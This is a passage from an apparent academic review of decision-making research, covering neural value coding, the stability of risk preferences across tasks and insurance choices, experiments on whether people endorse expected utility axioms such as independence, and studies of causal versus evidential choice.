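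If a gamble yields utilities of 0.2 and 0.8 equally often, V, the animal's running average of the utilities it has experienced, settles near 0.5, which is the gamble's expected utility. The animal needs no separate record of the odds. This would explain choices that match expected utility for familiar gambles, but not how the animal could value an unfamiliar gamble from stated odds.

A neural value signal is also compatible with several formulas. Zynda's rule, for example, always gives nine times the expected utility, so a neuron that tracks one also tracks the other. More generally, because researchers infer an option's value from an animal's choices, they should expect to find neural activity that varies with value, whatever process produces consistent choices.

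Shiva Farashahi and colleagues, in *Flexible Combination of Reward Information Across Primates* (2019), compared models that multiply the size of a reward by its probability with models that weight the two and add them. Multiplication fitted the choices of both people and monkeys better when the subjects were shown the probabilities, and addition fitted better when the subjects had to learn them.

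In *A Neuronal Prospect Theory Model in the Brain Reward Circuitry* (2022), Yuri Imaizumi and colleagues recorded from neurons while monkeys merely looked at gambles. The activity of many neurons fitted a utility multiplied by a distorted probability, as in prospect theory. No other recordings have matched the theory's formula more closely. But these recordings don't show how the brain computes the product, since a network could get the same result by adding logarithms or by learning a separate response to each combination of prize and probability.

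A signal might also have no influence on the choice. Sébastien Ballesta and colleagues tested this in *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causally Related to Economic Choices* (2020) by electrically stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys, which changed their choices between juices. Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argue in *The Case Against Economic Values in the Orbitofrontal Cortex (or Anywhere Else in the Brain)* (2021) that animals could learn directly which action to take, or compare options feature by feature, without computing a value for each. The stimulation results show that the region contributes to the choice, but they don't rule out every process that works without such values.

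### Signals that depend on the context

In expected utility theory, the utility of an outcome doesn't depend on what else is available. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad reported in 2008 that neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex responded to a juice in the same way whichever other juice was offered with it. But Padoa-Schioppa found in 2009 that the neurons adjust to the range of values offered over a longer period. An offer worth 2 takes a neuron halfway up its range of activity if the best offers are worth 4, but only a quarter of the way if they are worth 8.

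This adjustment can be useful because a neuron has a limited range, much of which would otherwise go unused. Aldo Rustichini and colleagues argued in 2017 that, given how these neurons respond, the adjustment maximizes an animal's expected reward. Preferences can therefore remain stable even when the scale for measuring value changes with the context, provided that the brain corrects for the change when it compares options.

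Kenway Louie, Lauren Grattan and Paul Glimcher found a more immediate effect in another brain region, the parietal cortex, in 2011. A neuron's response to one option fell when the other options became more valuable. They explained this by divisive normalization, in which the brain divides each value by a total. In simplified form, with three options and a constant σ:

response to option 1 = V₁ ÷ (σ + V₁ + V₂ + V₃)

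Let the two best options be worth 10 and 8, the third be worth nothing, and σ be 2. The responses to the best two are then 10/20 = 0.50 and 8/20 = 0.40. If the third option is worth 7 instead, the responses fall to 10/27 = 0.37 and 8/27 = 0.30. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.07, so random variation in the neurons' activity will more often lead to the worse choice.

Louie, Mel Khaw and Glimcher reported such errors in monkeys and people in 2013. Sebastian Gluth and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in people in two experiments published in 2020, one of which repeated the original design. They found instead that a valuable third option attracted people's gaze. Ryan Webb, Glimcher and Louie replied that normalization does influence such choices. If they are right, someone with fixed preferences will choose less reliably when a valuable third option is available,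 and an experimenter could mistake the extra errors for a change in what that person wants.

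## Whether one person follows one rule across tasks and in daily life

If a person maximized expected utility with one stable utility function for money, a researcher could measure that function in one setting and use it to predict their choices in another. The theory allows tastes to change over the years, and someone who loves skiing may accept a risk on the slopes that she would never accept for cash. But a single utility curve should fit all the decisions she makes about similar sums of money in the same month.

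### Budget choices

Consistency within a single task is the easiest requirement to meet. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) tested it on a representative sample of the Dutch population. About 1,200 people from 700 households took part, according to slides by co-author Silverman (2015). In each of 25 rounds, participants divided tokens between a red account and a blue one, knowing that only one would pay out and that each was equally likely to. The computer varied how much a token bought in each account.

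The test relies on the economist Sydney Afriat's theorem that some utility function fits a person's choices nontrivially if and only if those choices satisfy the generalized axiom of revealed preference. If her choices imply, directly or through a chain of other choices, that she likes X at least as much as Y, the axiom requires that she never choose Y when X costs less than her budget.

Two rounds are enough to break the axiom. In this example, a participant has 100 tokens each time.

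| Round | Price of €1 in blue | Price of €1 in red | Her choice | Cost of her choice from the other round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 token | 2 tokens | €20 blue, €40 red | 40 + 2 × 20 = 80 tokens |
| 2 | 2 tokens | 1 token | €40 blue, €20 red | 2 × 20 + 40 = 80 tokens |

In round 1 she could have had €40 in blue and €20 in red with 20 tokens to spare, so she seems to prefer what she took. In round 2 she could have had her round 1 choice, again with 20 tokens to spare, but she turned it down, so no utility function fits both choices.

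Choi and colleagues measured the size of such contradictions with Afriat's critical cost efficiency index. To calculate it, they shrank every budget by the same proportion until the contradiction disappeared. With 80 tokens instead of 100, she could not have bought either rejected option and had tokens left over, so her score is 0.80. A person with no contradictions scores 1.

The average score in the Dutch sample was about 0.88, far above what random choices would produce. In the 2011 working paper, men were more consistent than women, and younger people more than older people. A score one standard deviation higher went with 15–19% more household wealth, even among people with similar incomes, education and families. Choosing consistently may help people build wealth, though some other ability could cause both.

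A high score is consistent with rules other than expected utility maximization. Someone who likes blue and puts all her tokens there gets €100 in blue in round 1 and €50 in blue in round 2. She scores a perfect 1, because she always takes as much blue money as she can. But in round 2 she picked an even chance of €50 over an even chance of €100, which no expected utility maximizer who likes money would do. Another participant might always put the same amount in each account, so that the draw doesn't matter. He also scores 1, even though he ignores probabilities.

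### Insurance records

Insurance offers a test with larger stakes and several decisions by the same household. Many policies have a deductible, the part of each claim that the household pays itself, and a lower deductible costs more. Suppose a household has a 5% chance each year of one claim on its house and the same chance on its car. Cutting either deductible from $500 to $250 would save it 0.05 × 250 = $12.50 a year on average. Suppose it pays $20 for the cut on the house but refuses to pay $15 for the cut on the car. A household risk-averse enough to pay $20 for the first cut would also pay $15 for the second, so one level of risk aversion can't explain both choices.

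Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?*, compared the deductibles that households chose for home and car insurance. Their model assumes that households maximize expected utility and know their true claim rates. They rejected the hypothesis of stable risk preferences, and many households appeared more risk-averse about their homes than about their cars. The result held under several alternative assumptions.

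The test depends on what households believe. If the household in the example thinks it has a 10% chance of a claim on the house, the lower deductible is worth $25 a year to it on average, and it would pay $20 even if it were indifferent to risk. A household that distorts probabilities consistently could also look unstable to an economist who assumes expected utility, if its claim rates differ between policies. Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum (2016), in *Inference under stability of risk preferences*, therefore assumed that preferences are stable across three kinds of insurance and worked out which values fit each household, in a model that includes expected utility and several rivals. Because this method assumes stability, it can show what stable preferences would have to look like but can't test whether people have them.

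A more modest hypothesis is that someone who takes more risk than her colleagues in one decision also takes more in others, even if everyone is more cautious about some things than about others. Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues tested this in *How General Are Risk Preferences?* (2012) on 12,752 American employees of the aluminium producer Alcoa. Each employee had chosen coverage for five kinds of insurance and decided how much of their retirement savings to put in nearly risk-free funds. Alcoa had introduced new benefits in 2004, so the employees had to make many of these choices afresh.

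| Pair of decisions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Short-term and long-term disability insurance | 0.59 |
| Health and prescription drug insurance | 0.40 |
| Health and dental insurance | 0.24 |
| Health and short-term disability insurance | 0.23 |
| Health insurance and retirement savings | 0.06 |

The average correlation over all fifteen pairs was 0.19. This might be partly because people in poor health want more of every kind of cover, but the correlations between insurance choices fell only slightly when Einav and colleagues controlled for predicted and actual claims.

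They had expected lower correlations and argue that 0.19 is quite high. People with perfectly stable preferences can produce a correlation near zero when they have only a few options. Suppose 100 employees who differ in risk aversion choose between a risky and a safe version of each of two policies. The first policy's safe version is so cheap that everyone except the least risk-averse employee buys it. The second's is so expensive that only the most risk-averse employee buys it. Each employee's risk aversion is the same in both choices, but the correlation between the choices is 0.01.

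For comparison, Einav and colleagues found that the employees' other insurance choices predicted a given insurance choice at least about four times as well as demographic details did. They also compared the same employees' health insurance choices in 2003 and 2004, before and after the redesign, and found a correlation of only 0.20. When the options stayed the same from 2004 to 2005, the correlation was between 0.85 and 0.9, presumably because most people left their policies alone. Neither correlation measures how stable people's preferences were, since the first is affected by the change in options and the second by inertia.

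Einav and colleagues then estimated how many employees made decisions that a single level of risk aversion could explain. About 30% did so across all six decisions, if beliefs or biases were allowed to differ between decisions by an amount that was the same for everyone. Without that allowance, under 10% did. Leaving out retirement savings raised the 30% to 38%, but 26% of employees had taken the safest option in all five kinds of insurance. Either extreme caution or a habit of always buying the most cover would explain this pattern.

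How consistently people choose also seems to depend on the size of the stakes. Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018) compared households' choices in three property policies and two liability policies. The households kept roughly the same rank in decisions with stakes of similar size, but not in decisions with very different stakes. Differences in wealth or access to credit didn't seem to explain this.

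Insurance records show a household's claims but not how likely it thought a claim was, and a larger sample would not fill that gap. Starc, Ericson and colleagues (2016) point out in *Inferring Risk Perceptions and Preferences using Choice from Insurance Menus* that people may buy a lot of cover because they dislike risk or because their risk is high. They propose separating the two explanations by studying how people choose from different menus of plans. Their method doesn't assume that people's beliefs are accurate, but it requires more than one choice from one menu.

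The records also list only the options that one insurer or employer offered. Einav and colleagues could find housing wealth for about a third of their sample, and accounting for it changed their results little, but they couldn't see employees' other savings. An expected utility maximizer considers all her risks together, so an uninsured risk elsewhere can change how much insurance she wants. Two employees with the same utility function might therefore choose differently, and one employee might seem inconsistent to a researcher who saw only some of her finances. Researchers also can't tell from the records whether people compared the options. For about a tenth of the Alcoa employees, every insurance choice matched the default.

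### Questionnaires and laboratory tasks

In a laboratory, researchers control the options and can state the odds. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) used this control to compare many measures of risk preference in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*. According to a University of Basel press release, 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 completed 39 tests over a day, and 109 of them repeated the tests six months later. Some tests asked people how willing they were to take risks, and others asked how often they did risky things such as smoking. The rest were tasks with real money, such as choosing between gambles or pumping up a virtual balloon that earned more with each pump but might burst.

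The researchers looked for a general factor, a single underlying quantity that would explain why people who score high on one test also score high on others. They found one in the questionnaires, and it extended to the risky activities people reported. According to the University of Basel's project page, the factor accounted for 61% of the explained variance (the variation that the statistical model captured, not all the differences between people). It was also highly reliable over six months.

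The tasks with money, by contrast, correlated weakly with the questionnaires and poorly with one another. Hertwig, a co-author, said in a press release on the news service idw that the behavioural tasks clearly "don't assess risk preference across situations".

This is a problem for anyone who treats choices between gambles as the best evidence of what people want. The questionnaires agree with one another much better, but this may be partly because people answer them all from the same picture of themselves. A stable trait of this kind also needn't be a utility function, since a person who is reliably bolder than her friends could be using the same simple heuristics with different thresholds. People may also smoke because they enjoy it or because their friends do, whatever their attitude to risk.

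Pedroni and colleagues examined six of the tasks more closely in *The Risk Elicitation Puzzle* (2017), with the same 1,507 people. How much risk a person took in one task poorly predicted how much she took in another, and her rank in the group on one task poorly predicted her rank on another. The prospect theory parameters they estimated for each person were also inconsistent across tasks. This was partly because participants seemed to use different strategies in different tasks. Such differences in strategy are more direct evidence against a single rule than a low correlation is, because they concern how people chose and not only how much risk they took. People's answers to problems like Newcomb's also vary between versions.

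### Measurement error

Defenders of stable preferences reply that the tasks may simply be noisy. If a person's choices in a balloon game depend largely on luck and lapses of attention, they can't correlate strongly with anything. Psychologists have used a formula for this since the early twentieth century:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

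A measure's reliability is how strongly it would correlate with itself if people took it again and nothing about them had changed. Suppose people have exactly the same preferences in two tasks, and each task has a reliability of 0.4. The observed correlation between the tasks will be only 0.4. A researcher who expected something near 1 would wrongly conclude that preferences differ between the tasks.

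The same formula limits how much of a low correlation can be explained by measurement error. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and a task has 0.4, perfectly stable preferences should produce a correlation of √0.32, or about 0.57. If the observed correlation is 0.1, the correction raises it only to about 0.18, so the two must mostly measure different things. The correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. Researchers also have to estimate reliability from repeated tests, and their estimates will be too high if participants remember their earlier answers.

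Ben Gillen, Erik Snowberg and Leeat Yariv developed a better correction in *Experimenting with Measurement Error* (2019). They asked students at the California Institute of Technology similar questions more than once and used each answer to correct for the error in the other. This substantially raised the correlations between different measures of risk attitude. So some of the apparent instability in earlier experiments was noise, and a low correlation between the answers to two single questions is weak evidence that a person has two sets of preferences.

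Noise doesn't explain every gap. In *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept Are Probably Less Correlated Than You Think* (2017), Jonathan Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues asked 3,000 American adults what they would pay for a lottery ticket and what they would demand to give one up. People who would pay more did not generally demand more. Each price was fairly stable over time and closely related to a different set of other risk-aversion measures, which would not happen if both prices were very noisy. The result resembles the preference reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic found.

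In the largest recent review, Alexandra Bagaïni and colleagues (2025) combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from more than half a million people. Self-reports were more stable over time than behavioural tasks, as in the Basel study. But different measures agreed poorly with one another, less than one would expect if each person had a single risk preference. The reviewers question whether the measures all capture the same thing.

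In *The Risk Elicitation Puzzle Revisited* (2021), Felix Holzmeister and Matthias Stefan asked participants directly about the differences. Across four standard tasks, people's apparent risk aversion varied about as much as if they had chosen at random in each. But participants were surprisingly well aware of how risky their choices had been in each task. People who had made careless errors would be unlikely to know this, so some participants may have meant to take more risk in one task than in another. A single utility function for money doesn't allow that when the sums are similar.

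## Whether people accept the rules when shown them

A theory that predicts people's choices badly may still state a standard they hold. Savage believed that expected utility theory stated his. He had made both of the usual choices in Allais's problem, and then reversed one of them. Savage, in *Allais's Paradox*, redescribed the gambles as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, in which the number on the one ticket drawn determines the prize:

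| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage at first preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. If one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, his choice makes no difference in either pair. On the other eleven tickets, gamble 1 is the same as gamble 3, and gamble 2 is the same as gamble 4. So he asked himself whether he would rather have $500,000 outright or ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. He preferred the outright sum, so he kept gamble 1, switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3, and wrote that he had "corrected an error."

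Savage compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio, which brings the total to $2,228.41, because the difference seems small. The man then realizes that if he already owned the car, he wouldn't spend $93.85 on a radio for it.

Savage was relying on his sure-thing principle, a version of the independence axiom. Under this principle, where two options have the same outcome, that outcome shouldn't affect the choice between them. The table shows that his first preferences conflict with the principle, but not whether he should give up one of the preferences or the principle itself. He could have kept his preference for gamble 4 and switched to gamble 2, or kept both preferences and dropped the principle. *On rereading Savage* (2021) uses the paradox in this way, to show what the axioms imply rather than to dismiss them.

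The layout also helps his case. Gamble 4 could pay out on tickets 12 to 21 instead, with the same chance of winning, and the second question would then no longer look like the first. Someone who cares only about prizes and their chances has to treat the two layouts alike, but she may find the principle much more compelling in one than in the other.

### Error and disagreement

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, count a violation of an axiom as a mistake if the person would not stand by it once she fully understood the axiom and her choices. If she would still stand by it, she disagrees with the axiom. On one reading of the experiments, most violations are mistakes by people who accept the axiom, like slips in arithmetic. Critics reply that people accept the axiom because of how experimenters present it, or that the preference that violates it is reasonable.

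Allais held that these choices were reasonable. Mongin (2019) emphasizes in *The Allais paradox* that Allais meant his problem as an argument about how a rational man would choose, not as a prediction about real people. Tickets 12 to 100 matter to someone who values security, because they help to make $500,000 certain in gamble 1, while no prize is certain in gamble 3.

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory of this kind in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). A person starts from a gamble's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the chance of getting at least that much. Let r(p) = p², as for the person in the Newcomb example who squared the chance of the better outcome. Give $0 a utility of 0, $500,000 a utility of 1, and $2,500,000 a utility of k:

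Gamble 1: 1

Gamble 2: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × (k − 1) ≈ 0.97 + 0.01k

Gamble 3: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121

Gamble 4: 0.10² × k = 0.01k

She prefers both gamble 1 and gamble 4 whenever k is between 1.21 and 2.99. The arithmetic resembles that of cumulative prospect theory, but Buchak interprets r as the person's willingness to risk a bad outcome for the chance of a good one, not as a distortion of the probabilities, which the person knows. The person's preferences remain transitive, and she never prefers a gamble that gives her a worse chance of every prize. If people who violate independence have reasons like these, they should reject that axiom on reflection and accept the others.

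### Arguments for and against

In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon reported an experiment with business executives. He gave them decisions designed to produce violations of several axioms, discussed the violations with them, and let them change their answers. Those who had violated transitivity tended to want to correct their choices. But discussing choices with an expert puts pressure on people to agree, and Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviews about preference reversals probably did the same.

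In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tried to better balance the pressure on people to accept or reject the axiom. They asked 29 people to answer a version of Allais's problem with imaginary prizes. They then gave those who violated the axiom an argument for it, and those who obeyed it Allais's argument against it. Few changed their answers, and violating the axiom remained the most common response.

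Economists at the University of Osnabrück have since repeated this test with 147 people and real money. Of these, 60 violated the axiom before reading an argument and 61 did so afterwards. The totals barely changed, but many people switched sides:

| First choices | Argument they read | Participants | Switched sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated the axiom | Savage's | 60 | 32 (53%) |
| Obeyed the axiom | Allais's | 87 | 33 (38%) |

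After reading one short argument, 44% of participants changed sides. Most of them probably had no settled view of the axiom at first, or held one only weakly. This is a reason not to treat either their first or their second answers as what they really think.

The type of violation mattered too. At first, violations were split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and the opposite one, which nobody has defended. Afterwards, 50 people showed Allais's pattern and 11 the opposite one. Savage's argument persuaded at least 59% of those who had started with the opposite pattern to obey the axiom, but at most 48% of those who had started with Allais's. We would expect this if the opposite pattern was mostly a mistake and some of the people who showed Allais's pattern disagreed with the axiom.

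### Choosing an axiom in advance

Nielsen and Rehbeck wanted participants to judge the axioms before seeing how their own choices measured up. They tested 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, in three stages:

1. Participants saw 18 rules, with coloured circles standing for unspecified gambles. For each, they decided whether to let the rule make a choice for them or to make it themselves. For example, someone who selected transitivity, and chose A over B and B over C, would automatically get A instead of C.
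2. They made 33 choices between gambles, taken from problems in which people often violate the axioms.
3. They saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and their choices, with an explanation. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave the conflict alone.

Any of these decisions could determine a participant's pay. To measure pressure to agree, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom as a rule. For example, the opposite of transitivity selects C over A for someone who prefers A to B and B to C. A participant who wanted to please the experimenters or avoid thinking would select these rules too.

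The table gives the results for the six axioms. "Irrelevant alternatives" requires a person who picks a gamble from a set of three to pick it again when one of the other two is removed. "Consistency" requires her to make the same choice whenever the same pair comes up. "Dominance" requires her to take a gamble that gives a better chance of exceeding any given amount. "Branch independence" requires her to make the same choice when the experimenter replaces a part common to both gambles with another common part, as in Savage's table.

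| Axiom | Selected the axiom | Selected its opposite | Conflicts with the axiom | Changed the choices | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 12% | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 11% | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Consistency | 85% | 5% | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Dominance | 90% | 9% | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Independence | 83% | 14% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
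| Branch independence | 82% | 15% | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |

Overall, participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of conflicts and dropped the axiom in only 13%. When their choices conflicted with one of the opposite rules, they changed the choices in 20% of cases and dropped the rule in 35%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the participants' own standards, but they don't claim that violations in general are mistakes.

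The results for independence, the axiom at issue between Savage and Allais, are much weaker. When participants' choices conflicted with the axiom they had selected, they changed the choices to fit it in 34% of cases, compared with 24% for its opposite. Nielsen and Rehbeck then tested independence online with 500 people. Three quarters selected the axiom and one quarter selected its opposite, so people found the axiom more attractive. But when their choices conflicted with the rule they had selected, they changed the choices in 31% of cases, whether the rule was the axiom or its opposite. These revisions therefore provide no evidence that people treated the axiom as more binding than its opposite.

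The more reflective participants were no keener to correct themselves either. The online group also took a test with questions whose obvious answer is wrong. Of those who scored below average, 36% changed their choices to fit independence and 17% dropped it, compared with 27% and 30% of those who scored above average. Mongin suggests identifying a group of rational subjects by their reflective judgements and giving some normative weight to their acceptance of a rule. A short reasoning test is a crude way to identify such a group, but the high scorers here were divided on independence.

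### Replications and a redesign

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the laboratory data in *Reconsidering mistakes*. The original analysis had given more weight to people with many conflicts and to axioms with many questions. Using better statistical tests, they confirmed that people selected every axiom more often than its opposite. But transitivity and irrelevant alternatives were the only axioms for which participants reliably corrected their choices to fit the axiom more often than to fit its opposite.

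They then repeated the experiment online with 451 people, testing only the independence of irrelevant alternatives. On average, participants corrected 21% of their violations of this axiom and 7% of their violations of its opposite. The effect is real but far smaller than in the laboratory. 78% of participants selected the axiom and 51% selected its opposite, so at least 29% selected two rules that require contrary choices, and many of them can't have understood what they were endorsing.

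Bayle and colleagues interpret the result for independence as a rejection of the axiom, but they also suggest that people fail to notice violations of complicated axioms. The results for dominance favour the second explanation. Dominance was the most popular axiom in Ohio, yet participants who violated it changed their choices in only 29% of cases. It's hard to believe that in the other cases they had considered the matter and preferred a worse chance of winning. If people leave obvious mistakes uncorrected because they don't see them or can't be bothered, they may do the same with violations of independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck found signs of fatigue, since participants left 31% of conflicts alone at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last.

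The strongest evidence of disagreement comes from Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*. They left out the nonsensical opposite rules, which they thought had made the axioms look good by comparison. They also called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of rules, and let all participants, including those who had not selected an axiom, revise all their decisions. The main displays showed what both gambles would pay for each number drawn, so that participants could see reasons for violating an axiom, such as avoiding regret.

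Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as intentional if the person did not endorse the axiom and still violated it at the end, and as a mistake if the person endorsed the axiom and had corrected their choices. The table gives intentional violations as a share of all violations in these two groups.

| Axiom | Endorsed at the start | Intentional, all participants | Intentional, only those who endorsed the axiom at the start |
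|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 83% | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 68% | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 54% | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 40% | 91% | 63% |

Much of the disagreement between the two experiments is therefore about whom to count. Nielsen and Rehbeck left out people who had declined an axiom, the people most likely to reject it. Herweg and colleagues included them, but their method has the opposite bias. Someone who declined the assistant and then violated the axiom counted as an intentional violator if she changed nothing afterwards, so tired participants could easily end up in that group. A person may also agree with the assistant's rule but decline the assistant because she wants to choose for herself. Only 55 of the 237 participants, or 23%, clearly fitted the description of an intentional violator across all four axioms.

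The difference in endorsement of branch independence, the principle behind Savage's table, is harder to explain away. In Ohio, 82% of students selected it, but only 40% did in Bonn, where Herweg and colleagues ran their experiment. Support for dominance was high in both places. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but if people firmly held branch independence, support for it shouldn't halve when an experimenter explains it differently and removes some silly alternatives.

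Together, the experiments support the first reading for dominance and, less firmly, for transitivity. Most people endorse these axioms however the experimenters present them, and when people who endorsed dominance resolved a conflict with it, they mostly did so in favor of the axiom. For independence, neither reading fits everyone. Some people accept it, some reject it for reasons like Allais's, and many seem to have no fixed opinion until someone gives them an argument.

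### What acceptance of an axiom would support

If people still accepted an axiom after seeing it presented in different ways and hearing the case against it, that would be good evidence that they hold that axiom as a standard, though not that they accept the rest of the theory. Expected utility theory and Buchak's theory both satisfy transitivity and dominance, so someone who accepts those axioms but not independence holds standards that both theories meet equally well. Even someone who accepted every axiom would be committed only to having consistent preferences.

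People's acceptance of an axiom isn't evidence that they use it when choosing. In Ohio, people who had selected an axiom violated it 30% of the time, and people who hadn't selected it did so 24% of the time. In Bonn, 41% of those who had selected an axiom violated it at least once, as did 39% of those who hadn't. If accepting an axiom influenced people's choices, those who accepted it should have violated it less. A person can use an axiom to check a decision afterwards, as Savage did with his tickets after reaching his first answers without it.

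## Experiments in which causal and evidential advice differ

Experiments can distinguish causal from evidential reasoners by using an act that is a sign of something it doesn't cause, but not by using stated gambles. Sloman and Hagmayer (2006) proposed in *The causal psycho-logic of choice* that people deliberating about such an act consider only its effects. In their theory, people treat their own choice as an intervention, which sets a variable from outside and so gives no evidence about the variable's usual causes.

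### Choosing as intervening

Sloman and Hagmayer took their formal tools from causal Bayes nets, which have arrows from causes to effects and probabilities for each effect given its causes. Someone who observes an effect can reason back along the arrows to its likely causes. If she produces the effect herself, the arrows that normally lead to it no longer apply, so she has to delete them before working out what will follow. Sloman and Hagmayer suggest that people build a simplified model of this sort, imagine making each choice in it, and compare the results.

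Suppose half the people in a town eat carefully. Of these, 80% take a daily vitamin pill and 90% are in good health. Of the others, 20% take the pill and 30% are in good health. The pill itself does nothing. Four in five pill-takers are careful eaters, so a survey would find:

Good health among people who take the pill: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%

Good health among people who don't: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 42%

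When a resident imagines deciding to take the pill, she removes the causal link from careful eating to pill-taking. Her chance of being a careful eater stays at 50% whatever she decides. Her chance of good health is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% with or without the pill, so she has no reason to buy it.

Hagmayer and Sloman (2009), in *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions*, tested the theory in four experiments. In the first two, participants chose according to the causal structure behind a scenario rather than the statistical relation between actions and outcomes. In the other two, they treated choices and interventions similarly. Nichols and Danks (2007), in *Decision Making Using Learned Causal Structures*, describe the basic comparison, which Hagmayer and Sloman had already used in 2005. All participants learn that A goes together with a desirable result.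 One group is told that A causes the result, and another that a third thing causes both. People wanted to bring about A when it was the cause, and were comparatively indifferent to it when it wasn't.

Someone who took advice straight from the survey figures wouldn't give these answers, but a thoughtful evidential reasoner could. A resident of the town probably knows whether she eats carefully. If she does, her chance of good health is 90% with or without the pill, so taking it would be no evidence about her health, and evidential decision theory doesn't recommend it either. This is the tickle defence again, and it is available in many scenarios where two things share a cause.

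People also sometimes act to produce good news. In *Causal Versus Diagnostic Contingencies* (1984), George Quattrone and Amos Tversky had participants hold an arm in very cold water before and after exercise. Some heard that people with healthy hearts can bear the cold for longer after exercise, and others heard the opposite. Most participants changed how long they held their arm in the water in the direction that would indicate a healthy heart, and most denied having tried to. Hagmayer and Sloman discuss this kind of self-deception as a case of faulty causal inference.

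### Learning the causes from experience

An experimenter who tells participants what causes what also hints that causes matter, so Nichols and Danks let 48 students discover the causes for themselves. The students saw a series of plants, each treated with one, both or neither of two fertilizers. They then picked a fertilizer to make a new plant bloom, with $1 at stake. When only one fertilizer worked, 94% picked it. When both worked but one was stronger, 81% picked the stronger one.

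In a further task, 16 of the students chose between giving a rose nitrogen and giving it a fertilizer that worked by adding nitrogen. Nitrogen made the rose bloom 80% of the time, and a bloom then paid $1. The fertilizer made it bloom 60% of the time, and a bloom then paid $3. Eleven chose the fertilizer, which had an expected payoff of $1.80 compared with $0.80 for nitrogen, so most of them didn't just pick the option most likely to make the rose bloom. But in all of these tasks, the option that was the better cause of a good outcome was also the better sign of one, so an evidential reasoner would have made the same choices.

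Meder and Hagmayer (2009), in *Causal Induction Enables Adaptive Decision Making*, tested a case where causal and evidential advice differ. They told 60 students that two genes, A and B, control how much vaccine a bacterium makes. Each active gene added 100 units. The students made 100 choices between substance L, substance W and doing nothing, and saw which genes became active each time. For one group, L activated A, which could then activate B. For two other groups, L acted on A and B separately. The students then made ten more choices without seeing any results, with a new substance available that always activated A.

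The table compares the new substance with L, the better of the old ones. The estimate from association assumes that B will accompany A as often as it did before.

| | L activates A, which activates B | L activates each gene separately (weaker effects) | L activates each gene separately (stronger effects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often B was active when A was | 75% | 65% | 75% |
| Value of L | 131 | 130 | 150 |
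| Value of the new substance, from association | 175 | 165 | 175 |
| Value of the new substance, from causal structure | 175 | 100 | 100 |
| Average choices of the new substance, out of 10 | 7.8 | 4.2 | 3.3 |

A student who relied on the association between the genes would have switched to the new substance in every group. In the first group, 70% of students preferred it, but only 33% did in the other two. Hagmayer and Meder likewise report in *Repeated causal decision making* that people's choices depended strongly on their causal beliefs.

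Timing helped the students, because in the first group B became active a second after A, while in the others both genes became active together. Some students also got the structure wrong. Between 70% and 85% of each group picked the right diagram when Meder and Hagmayer tested them afterwards. Those who switched to the new substance by mistake may therefore have been reasoning causally from the wrong model.

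### Familiar decisions

People know little about invented bacteria beyond what the experiment tells them, but they already have opinions about their health and savings. Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025), in *Causal information changes how we reason*, asked 337 Americans four multiple-choice questions about such matters. For each question, participants saw a diagram of the relevant causes, a text with the same content, or neither. One question concerned Robert, who has high blood pressure and a mother with type 2 diabetes, and who drives even short distances. The right answer was that he should take medication for his blood pressure, and one of the wrong answers was that he should walk twice a month instead of driving.

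Participants answered 61.6% of the questions correctly without any causal information, 53.5% with the text and 50.1% with the diagram, although the information was designed to point them to the right answer. With or without it, they drew on their own experience, their views on side effects and their guesses about what Robert or someone like him would find easy to do. People who said that the text partly matched their beliefs did worse than others, perhaps because they had trouble reconciling the two.

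This is good evidence that people don't simply imagine an intervention in whatever model they are given, but not that they ignore causes. Someone who picks the walks because she expects Robert to enjoy them and walk more is reasoning about what the advice would cause, but from her own model. Kleinberg and colleagues didn't test what participants knew beforehand, so they can't tell whether participants reasoned badly or reasoned well from mistaken beliefs.

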